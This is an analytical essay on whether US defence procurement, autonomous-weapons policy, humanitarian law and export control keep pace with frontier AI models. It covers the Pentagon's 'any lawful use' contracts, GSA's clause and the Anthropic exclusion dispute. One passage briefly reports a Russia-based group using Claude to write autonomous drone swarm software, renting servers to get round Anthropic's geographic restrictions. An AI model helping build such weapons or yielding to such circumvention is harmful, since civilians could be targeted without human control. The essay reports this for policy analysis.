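# Whether Defence Procurement and Autonomous Weapons Law Has Kept Pace with Frontier AI Models

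## Frontier models, the rules that apply to them, and the claim of lag

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, so a model that counts as frontier in spring may be well behind by autumn. "General-purpose" means that the developer did not train the model for a single task. The same Claude, GPT or Gemini model can draft letters, summarise intelligence reports or write software, and its users adapt it to civil or military work.

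In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four developers of frontier models, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The department, commonly called the Pentagon, has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Most of the rules on buying military software, autonomous weapons, conduct in war and exporting sensitive technology are older than these contracts, and a common complaint is that they have fallen behind.

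### How a frontier model differs from earlier military software

Armed forces used machine learning long before they bought chatbots. Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017, finds and labels objects in imagery and video so that analysts know where to look for unusual activity, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The autonomous drones in Ukraine also use AI built for narrow tasks. Dozens of Ukrainian units use the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, whose onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres of flight. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), its maker, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, describes simple image-recognition tools that are "very different" from the data-centre AI behind Claude. A tester can write down what such a system should recognise,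 fly it many times and count the errors.

Nobody can write a comparable specification for a frontier model, because one model has so many uses. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept, a US news site, obtained by suing the government. The four companies agreed to build prototypes for "warfighting", automated decision-making, logistics and military intelligence, all from the same kind of underlying model. A rule that sorts products by purpose is hard to apply to such models.

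Suppliers also keep changing their models, and the Pentagon wants them to. According to Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 contains a 30-day "AI Model Parity" requirement, meant to bring new commercial models into military use within about a month of their release. A new version may behave very differently from the old one. In November 2026 the US evaluation firm Vals AI published a test that asked models to mark military targets in battlefield scenes and satellite photographs. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6 percent of its responses to the satellite images. Claude Opus 5.5, the current version, did so in 92 percent. Over the same period the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44 percent to 13 percent, according to NDTV's *AI Models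 Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. The Vals researchers link the change in Claude to Anthropic's January 2026 rewrite of the document that sets out how the model should behave. If they are right, a general revision of the model's values changed how it responds to targeting requests. The test does not directly show how the versions on the Pentagon's classified networks behave, but Opus 4.5's behaviour would be a poor basis for approving the same use of Opus 5.5.

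Even a single version of a model is hard to predict, because engineers find out what it does by testing it after training. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft Copilot how language models might serve armed forces, repeated the conversation on another day and got different suggestions for no apparent reason. They regard the inconsistency as a major concern for any military application. Their Copilot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which is several generations old, but developers still sell models whose answers vary from one run to the next. In early 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon over that point, and his assessment also covered his own company's product.

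Finally, the supplier may control access. An army owns the missiles it buys, but a frontier model often runs on servers operated by the developer or a cloud company, under a usage policy that contractually limits what customers may do with it. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon moved to exclude it as a supplier. OpenAI says its contracts with the Pentagon allow no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

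This control is incomplete, however, because some developers publish their model weights (the numbers learned in training), and anyone with a copy can run the model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. An army that dislikes a supplier's terms can instead use its own machines to run a published model that is a few months behind.

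### What armed forces are known to use the models for

The Pentagon has not published the full range of how it uses frontier models. Anthropic has named intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses. The Congressional Research Service notes press reports that Claude was used in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, a March 2026 commentary from the University of Oxford, cites reports that the Pentagon relied extensively on Claude in the war with Iran while it was trying to remove Anthropic from its systems. She adds that the British Ministry of Defence gets Anthropic's models mainly through the US software company Palantir. Pentagon officials counted 378 AI uses across the department in February 2026, but that figure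 covers AI of every kind, and GAO's examples range from automatic target recognition to AI agents.

In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that the Pentagon uses Claude or any other frontier model in weapons that fire by themselves.

The nearest counter-example since then comes from Russia. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, describes a freelance group that used Claude, a frontier model, to write software for a swarm of autonomous attack drones. The design put a much smaller language model on board each drone, which could select targets, including a "person" class, and order detonation without human involvement, according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation*. The developers said the Russian Defence Ministry funded them, which Anthropic could not verify. Nobody has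 reported that the swarm flew in combat. The threat report also describes five other cases of people using Claude to write weapons software, three in China, one in Russia and one in Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

All of this comes from the public record. Armed forces classify their weapons programmes, so a lack of public information about a use is only weak evidence that the use does not exist.

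### Four bodies of law

Procurement law governs how a government chooses a supplier, what terms it may accept and how it can end the relationship. In the United States, purchases ordinarily follow detailed federal acquisition rules. The Pentagon can also sign an other transaction agreement, a contract for research or prototypes that falls outside most of those rules and whose terms are largely negotiated by the parties. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) distinguishes AI purchases that agencies direct from those that vendors drive. The review examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon, and recommended that all four start to collect lessons learned systematically, which suggests that they were not yet doing so.

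Weapons policy is the set of rules a defence ministry makes for its own weapons. The main American text is Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems". It covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service explains that a commander who assesses the situation and then launches a weapon that operates by itself may satisfy the requirement. The directive is internal policy. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to it, and to report each year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, but as of April 2026 Congress had passed no law on how the Pentagon uses AI models or how reliable they must be.

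International humanitarian law, which American officials call the law of war, binds states and individuals in armed conflict. Its central texts are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their First Additional Protocol of 1977. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may direct force only against combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Under the rule of precautions, the people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the civilian harm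 would be excessive. Article 36 of the Protocol adds weapons review, in which a state checks whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare complies with international law. None of these duties depends on the technology in use. They fall on people and states, so a commander who strikes on a model's advice is still the attacker. Words such as "expected", "anticipated" and "feasible" refer to what a human planner could know at the time.

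Export control limits who abroad may receive sensitive goods, software and know-how. A government lists the items, usually by technical description, and requires a licence for certain destinations or users. American law has separate regimes for arms and for dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses, and a general-purpose model is dual-use almost by definition. Model weights fit this scheme fairly well because they are files that can be transferred. Remote access fits badly because a foreigner who queries a model on an American server receives answers but never the model itself. The Russian drone developers used Claude remotely, renting commercial servers to get round Anthropic's own geographic restrictions.

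### The claim of lag

Legal scholars had named the problem before armies began buying chatbots. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls it the pacing problem. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he said that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". He and Allenby had edited a book on the subject, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). In 2009 the writer Larry Downes had stated the idea as a kind of law, that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats his version as the best statement of the problem.

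The second source of the claim is a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society could easily change its course but does not yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is plain, people and institutions depend on the technology, and change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review's online series, treats this as a tension between knowledge and control that goes deeper than Collingridge's own wording. On Collingridge's account, legislating faster would not solve the pacing problem, because legislators would have to act before they knew what harm to prevent.

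Rosen applies close to the strongest form of this complaint to military AI. The directive on autonomous weapons is internal policy, and the process for updating it is not designed to keep pace with the technology. Software that recommends targets falls below the directive's threshold, yet armed forces already use AI for this in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. In her view, neither law nor policy has dealt properly with the harm to civilians. Private contracts have filled the gap, and the Anthropic dispute showed how easily that arrangement breaks down. The same episode illustrates Collingridge's half of the argument, since the Pentagon gave itself up to six months to remove a product it had acquired under a contract less than a year old.

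OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led Epoch's index of language-model capability for about a year, and no model since has led for even four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the middle of 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the top score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. By comparison, as of April 2026 the Pentagon had not revised Directive 3000.09 since January 2023, two months before GPT-4 came out.

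The seven-week figure overstates the problem for lawmakers because it measures competition among a handful of companies as much as it measures progress, and no legislature needs a new statute each time one company overtakes another. A rule would be weakened by a change in a property it relies on. The jump from 6 percent to 92 percent in the Vals test is a better example of such a change than any leaderboard, though it is one test of a few model families.

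### Three rival views

Some people deny that there is a lag at all, because the rules that matter do not depend on the technology. Humanitarian law requires any attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and take precautions. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, selecting and engaging targets, so a weapon with a frontier model inside it would fall under the same rules as one with a simple image classifier. Azhnyuk, a practitioner, made a similar argument to NPR, saying that the worry about destructive tools is as old as fire or steel and that in the end a human decides how to use them. This is a strong argument that the law applies, but a weaker one that anyone can comply with it. A duty to do everything feasible to verify a target assumes that the commander has some idea how far to trust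 the source. That knowledge goes stale when a model changes every few months, and a legal adviser can be left with no useful advice to give about the latest update.

Another view accepts that something has gone wrong but rejects the word "lag", because American policy has moved very quickly towards fewer limits. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's usage restrictions in July 2025. Six months later, according to Rosen, Hegseth's strategy directed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all contracts within 180 days and to accept that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. The clause lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, whatever the developer's policy. The strategy also changed the meaning of "Responsible AI", which had been the Pentagon's name for its ethical principles and the testing and monitoring behind them. According to GAO, the term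 now also means using models free from usage-policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications. But these were executive memoranda, which the next secretary can reverse as quickly as this one issued them. Congress, which makes the durable rules, had still not legislated on the models by April 2026, so it can be true both that the Pentagon moved quickly and that Congress lagged.

A third group blames weak enforcement and a lack of political will. Its best evidence is that the Pentagon has had relevant rules since 2021 and has not carried them out. A memorandum that year set six tenets for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring, which is close to what a frequently updated model needs. For its October 2026 review, GAO questioned officials on ten AI projects. Four of them said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone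 would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of several hundred is a small sample, some were at an early stage, and most were not chatbots. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are a memo and not a department instruction. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office in charge of the tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, that 29 of 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April, and that the office's working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. It is hard to blame the age of the rules for the unfilled posts.

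The same audit complicates this view, because officials attributed the council's long silence partly to the work of writing guidance on generative AI, the family of technology to which frontier models belong. The people who were supposed to enforce the existing rules were busy with the new technology, so the pacing problem took the form of a staffing shortage. The Pentagon's experience also bears on the remedy in Marchant's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, which recommends soft law, meaning principles and guidelines without legal force, because officials can write and revise them quickly. The Pentagon's tenets are soft law and arrived early enough, but many of the projects they were meant for have followed them only in part.

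These views differ on particular rules, so testing them means asking the same four questions about each rule. Does it cover general-purpose models, or only finished weapons and listed products? How quickly have the responsible officials or legislators revised it, and in which direction? Does it address what is distinctive about such models: their many uses, constant updates and unpredictable behaviour, and the supplier's control over access? Who can enforce it against a government that is usually the buyer, the user and the author of the rule?

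## How the Pentagon bought frontier models, and the "any lawful use" clause

Recent purchase contracts are a good first test of the claim that the rules lag behind frontier models, because their drafters had these models in mind from the start. How much a contract restrains anyone depends on the legal route used for the purchase, which determines who writes the limits on use, who can enforce them and what happens in a dispute.

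### Three routes to a model

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the government's main rulebook for purchases. Under an ordinary FAR contract, the agency describes the work and the regulation supplies most of the other clauses, so a supplier that wants its own limits on use has to persuade the contracting officer to add them. Unlike a private customer, the government can also order changes on its own authority and end the contract for its own convenience. In return, the Contract Disputes Act gives the supplier a way to bring claims against the agency. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that the Act helps little against a use the supplier objects to, because the supplier typically has to keep performing while its claim is pending and usually gets only money if it wins.

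The commercial route is also a FAR purchase, but the agency normally accepts the vendor's standard licence unless a term conflicts with federal law. Federal spending law forbids an unlimited promise to cover the vendor's legal losses, for example, but a ban on using a chatbot for mass surveillance does not obviously conflict with any law, so the vendor's usage policy tends to enter the contract by default. A contracting officer who wants terms inconsistent with customary commercial practice needs a waiver, according to JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*. The vendor can enforce its limits by blocking requests or suspending the account. If it sold directly to the agency, formal disputes go through the Contract Disputes Act.

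An other transaction agreement has almost no default terms, so the parties negotiate limits on use, termination rights and dispute procedures themselves. According to Tillipman, the Contract Disputes Act does not apply, although the parties may copy its procedures into the agreement. A supplier with a strong bargaining position can therefore obtain limits that the FAR would not provide, but a weaker supplier may have no agreed way to pursue a complaint.

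Anthropic had its own other transaction agreement with the Pentagon, and the armed forces also used Claude on classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System. When a company builds another developer's model into its own product, the developer's limits may appear only in a commercial agreement between the two companies, and the Pentagon may have no direct obligations to the developer. Tillipman concludes that nobody can tell whether a developer's "red lines" are enforceable without knowing which contract structure applies.

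### From prototypes to "any lawful use"

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced the four awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July 2025. Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD's Biggest AI Deal Yet* reports that each was an other transaction agreement with a two-year window. The papers Biddle obtained show that the companies sold advice as well as software. They agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief it on new models' performance and run tabletop exercises with its staff. In exchange, the Pentagon could give them test data and briefings on its missions.

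The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of future frontier models, which would include their own. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Biddle that this creates a conflict of interest and that independent assessors would serve the public better. The drafters recognised that frontier models change quickly and can surprise their users, but relied on the suppliers to warn them.

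Anthropic says its Pentagon contracts never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth's strategy memorandum of 9 January (Department of War, 2026) made that position untenable. It gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. The memorandum separately orders the use of models free from usage policy constraints, which goes further than the clause because it applies to the model itself. Tillipman reads this order as covering refusals and technical guardrails as well as contract terms. The memorandum does not define lawful use or say who decides when lawfulness is in doubt, so in practice the Pentagon decides.

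A contract can permit every lawful use of a model without guaranteeing that the model will carry out every lawful request. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Google and xAI accepted "all lawful use" for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff access to commercial models, and removed some restrictions built into their models. OpenAI accepted the clause but supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, which may still refuse some requests. Anthropic wanted more control, and Claude stayed off the platform.

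The Pentagon appears to have tried to close that gap. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes an expanded version of OpenAI's contract that calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the executed agreement does not contain it. Biddle gives reasons to doubt this. His freedom of information request covered only executed documents, none of those released is marked as a draft, and a document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted the expanded version. A government lawyer confirmed that the clause was in the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Even after a lawsuit, outsiders have not been able to establish what the contract requires of the model.

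### OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, hours after Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. Under the extracts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes"; the extracts then add limits.

OpenAI says its contracts rule out using its system to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract language it has released is narrower. The published clause bars the Pentagon from using the system "to independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". Directive 3000.09 sets a looser test of human judgment. If it never requires human control of a weapon after launch, the clause forbids very little. The full agreement may contain stronger wording, but OpenAI has not published it.

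After public criticism, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced stricter terms on 2 March that bar intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before they could use its services. Tillipman objects to the word "intentionally". If an analyst asked for a broad summary of intercepted data and the model produced profiles of particular Americans, the Pentagon could say that nobody intended surveillance. The disclosed text has no definition that would settle the argument.

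OpenAI puts more weight on how it delivers the model. It runs the system in the cloud, controls access and monitoring, and involves staff with security clearances. It also says it does not supply models without safety training or install models on "edge devices", such as a computer on board a drone. It runs classifiers, which are programs that check whether people are using the model within the company's limits. Tillipman thinks the classifiers may be the most meaningful protection on paper, because they can stop a use as it happens, while a lawsuit comes afterwards. The cloud restriction offers limited protection, because it keeps the model off the weapon but a cloud model can still help choose the targets that others send to the weapon.

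She also asks what happens if a classifier blocks something that "any lawful use" permits. President Trump has since given an answer that favours the Pentagon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* dates to 6 June, covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which missions depend. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. A classifier that blocks a request prevents the system from being used for it, and an update to the classifier may count as a material modification. On a literal reading, OpenAI can keep its main safeguard only if the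 Pentagon agrees.

One of the released papers, an amendment of 27 February, allows OpenAI to place engineers in combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings", which could let the company see some of how the military uses its model. The government redacted all of the amendment's "System Oversight" section. Biddle found no such section in the papers from Google or xAI, but this is weak evidence that their classified deals lack one, because the government had not yet released those deals. The OpenAI papers also help with a question that Tillipman could not answer in March, when OpenAI had not said what kind of contract it had signed. They show that the Pentagon expanded the 2025 prototype deal through amendments, which suggests that an other transaction agreement still governs the relationship and that OpenAI has only the dispute procedure it negotiated.

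### The May agreements and the missing standard clause

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to bring their AI onto its classified networks. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI* lists Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and the start-up Reflection as the newer suppliers, alongside OpenAI, Google and xAI. *US DoD enters agreements with frontier AI companies amid Anthropic fight* (Whitford, 2026) cites a source familiar with the deals, who said the Pentagon had agreed to follow its existing policies on autonomous weapons and to respect Americans' civil and constitutional rights. The Pentagon was already bound by these rules, so its promises add something only if a supplier can enforce them.

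Hegseth's deadline for a standard clause passed on 8 July, but as of late October 2026 the Pentagon does not appear to have published one. An undated post on LexBlog described the planned language as not yet publicly released. The phrase appears in individual agreements, as OpenAI's extracts show. The Pentagon may also have circulated standard wording internally, but a company preparing a bid cannot look up the text it will have to accept.

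The Pentagon has also issued standard contract language on the Trump administration's "unbiased AI" principles, which require language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. A memorandum of 20 October gives contracting staff the templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an output appears to break the principles, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. Officials may also ask suppliers for their acceptable use policies, so the Pentagon evidently expects suppliers to continue to have them.

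Civilian procurement has publicly gone further. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, proposed a clause for AI purchases on 6 March 2026. It would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's system "for any lawful government purpose" for the length of the contract, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Tillipman notes that the draft also barred systems from refusing work because of the supplier's own policies. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explains that the clause would have overridden commercial licence terms, including ones the government had already accepted.

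GSA then dropped the sweeping licence in a June version of the clause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The law firm PilieroMazza says the new wording limits use to the purposes and scope of work in the contract. Comments closed on 3 August, according to National Law Review. GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) mentions a government licence without giving its scope, so it does not show whether the June limit survived.

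The final clause does address suppliers' frequent changes to their models, which set frontier models apart. A contractor must give 30 days' written notice before a material change, such as replacing the model, and must report an incident affecting government data within 72 hours. The Pentagon's "AI Model Parity" requirement, by contrast, is mainly meant to speed up updates.

### When the "existing" policy changes

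According to Whitford's source, the May agreements promise that the Pentagon will follow its existing policy on autonomous weapons. The June memorandum then ordered an update of that policy, Directive 3000.09, within 90 days and a review every year after that. Suppose the new directive drops a testing requirement from the 2023 version, and a unit uses a model supplied under one of these agreements in a weapon that has not passed the old test.

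If "existing" means existing when the contract was signed, the contract in effect incorporates the 2023 text, and the Pentagon is still obliged to this supplier to apply the old test. If it means existing at the time of use, the promise changes with the policy and no one has broken it.

OpenAI's published extracts support both readings. The sentence on testing cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023, which favours the reading that the contract is tied to that version. The sentence on human control refers to whatever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires, without a date, which suggests that a new policy would apply at once. OpenAI says that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". Tillipman replies that the public cannot assess how such a freeze would operate without the full agreement. The question is open for the May agreements, because only an anonymous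 paraphrase of them is available. A freeze matters only if the new policy is looser, because officials would have to follow a stricter one regardless of the contract.

If the frozen text prevails, the supplier, as a party to the contract, could bring a claim for breach. Under a FAR contract it would use the Contract Disputes Act, normally while continuing to provide the model. Under an other transaction agreement it would use whatever procedure the parties had agreed. It would first have to discover the breach, which is difficult when the use is classified. Biddle reports that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. The supplier would also struggle to show a financial loss, since the Pentagon would presumably have paid its bills.

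The supplier could instead block the use or threaten to withdraw, but the June memorandum makes that risky. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with its policies, including the rule against preventing use. The instruction also covers subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. A single refusal might not amount to a pattern, but the risk would probably deter most suppliers.

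Nobody else is in a better position to enforce the promise. The contract binds only the parties that signed it, so a soldier who has to use the weapon, a civilian it injures or a member of Congress would ordinarily have no claim under it. The directive is internal policy. The June memorandum states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the United States. So although the old policy may formally bind the Pentagon, the new one would almost certainly govern in practice.

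### Who should decide what is lawful

The Pentagon's best argument is that a private company should not have authority over the military. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, concluded from the Anthropic dispute that no single company should control the US military's rules and policies. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can remove a software company's chief executive. Commanders also face situations that contract drafters did not foresee, and they cannot wait for a supplier's lawyers during an operation. *Pentagon AI Integration and Anthropic* (Fattahi, 2026) reports that officials saw "considerable grey area" in Anthropic's two limits and called case-by-case negotiation "unworkable".

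Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, state this worry more carefully. They say a state has decision sovereignty if it controls six things: which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks pass between models, which version runs, what the system refuses, what it logs, and who gives final approval. A supplier can weaken that control without bad intent. An ordinary update may change what the model refuses, and the supplier has bargaining power because it could withdraw. The jump in Claude's target marking in the Vals test illustrates the point about updates, since a later revision could reverse it just as suddenly.

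Their argument is conceptual and untested by experiment, and it supports a different remedy from the one Hegseth chose. They want the state to run its own software layer around the models so that it can set the limits, keep the records and switch suppliers. An "any lawful use" clause provides none of this. A military that signs the clause and depends on a single model can still lose service when a server fails or the supplier retires a version.

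Critics reply that "lawful" is too weak a limit when legislators have barely addressed the subject. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues argue in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* that the Pentagon's appeal to existing law exploits a gap, because few rules are specific to military AI and the United States has opposed new ones. Fattahi adds that the arrangement leaves private providers to supply the missing restraint and then penalises the one that did. He goes too far when he says that almost any military application qualifies as lawful, since humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians whatever software is used. The critics have a stronger case on questions that older law leaves open, such as how reliable a model must be and how much a person must check before acting on its advice.

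Suppliers' own limits fill little of this gap and would be a poor starting point for military AI law. Dorsey and colleagues call Anthropic's two guardrails "quite minimal". The guardrails protect American citizens from mass surveillance but presumably not anyone else, and they may allow software that recommends targets to a human.

Michael's argument is strong against a supplier that claims a veto during an operation. It is weaker against a limit that the Pentagon accepted before signing, because an official with authority to bind the government agreed to that limit and could have chosen another supplier. The Pentagon's dependence on Claude complicates this answer. Claude was for a time the only frontier model on classified networks, and Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. The Pentagon now has agreements with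 seven other suppliers, so it has less reason to demand identical terms from all of them, provided that their models can do the work.

### Whether procurement can serve as governance

Tillipman calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and argues that it cannot replace public law. The agreements are negotiated in private and bind only the two parties, whereas statutes are debated openly and bind everyone they cover. OpenAI rewrote its surveillance terms within days because of protests by customers and technology workers, and the public learned of the change from a post on X. Tillipman also argues that a supplier can generally obtain a remedy only after the contested use, when the government has already acted on its own interpretation of the law.

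Civilian procurement provides the best evidence against a sweeping version of her claim, because it shows that procurement can govern suppliers. GSA published a draft, took comments, dropped its most aggressive term from the next version and had a binding clause in force in under eight months, which is quick compared with legislation. The clause applies to a whole class of purchases. Under the "unbiased AI" templates, a buyer can also impose rules on how a model behaves, with a complaints procedure and contractual grounds for action if the supplier does not correct a problem.

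In both of those cases the government restricts somebody else. The disputed limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons restrict the government itself, and Tillipman's argument is strong there because the government interprets the limits, controls much of the evidence and can end the contract. OpenAI's technical controls are the most serious attempt to avoid this problem, but they last only as long as the Pentagon tolerates them. Altman told staff he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. If he is right, a limit in OpenAI's contract restrains the Pentagon only until it moves the task to another supplier's model, whereas a limit in a statute would apply whichever supplier it used.

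## The exclusion of Anthropic and the two court rulings

When Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier's products from federal or defence systems. The Pentagon made two designations, one under a 2010 statute and one under a 2018 statute. Both statutes predate the market for frontier models. Anthropic challenged both designations. In August 2026 a federal judge in California struck down the one under the 2010 statute, and four weeks later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but it cannot enforce the far wider ban it first announced.

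### Two limits and an ultimatum

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out a largely undisputed history. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. By January 2026 the usage policy for that work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

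In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In emails to Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, Amodei argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers never considered when they wrote existing law, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He objected to autonomous weapons, as he did in public, because the models were not yet reliable enough. Only new law could remove the surveillance objection, even if models improved enough to remove the one about weapons. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

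Michael's account shows why officials distrusted this position. He says Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond one of the limits. Lin treated this as an offer of exceptions, but a commander could reasonably see having to call a private company during an operation as giving that company a veto. Officials also heard that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

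Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

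### The orders of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency, in a post on Truth Social, to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would stop a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

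The same day, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its platform for federal staff. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the consequences of working with it. The company estimated that the full ban would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

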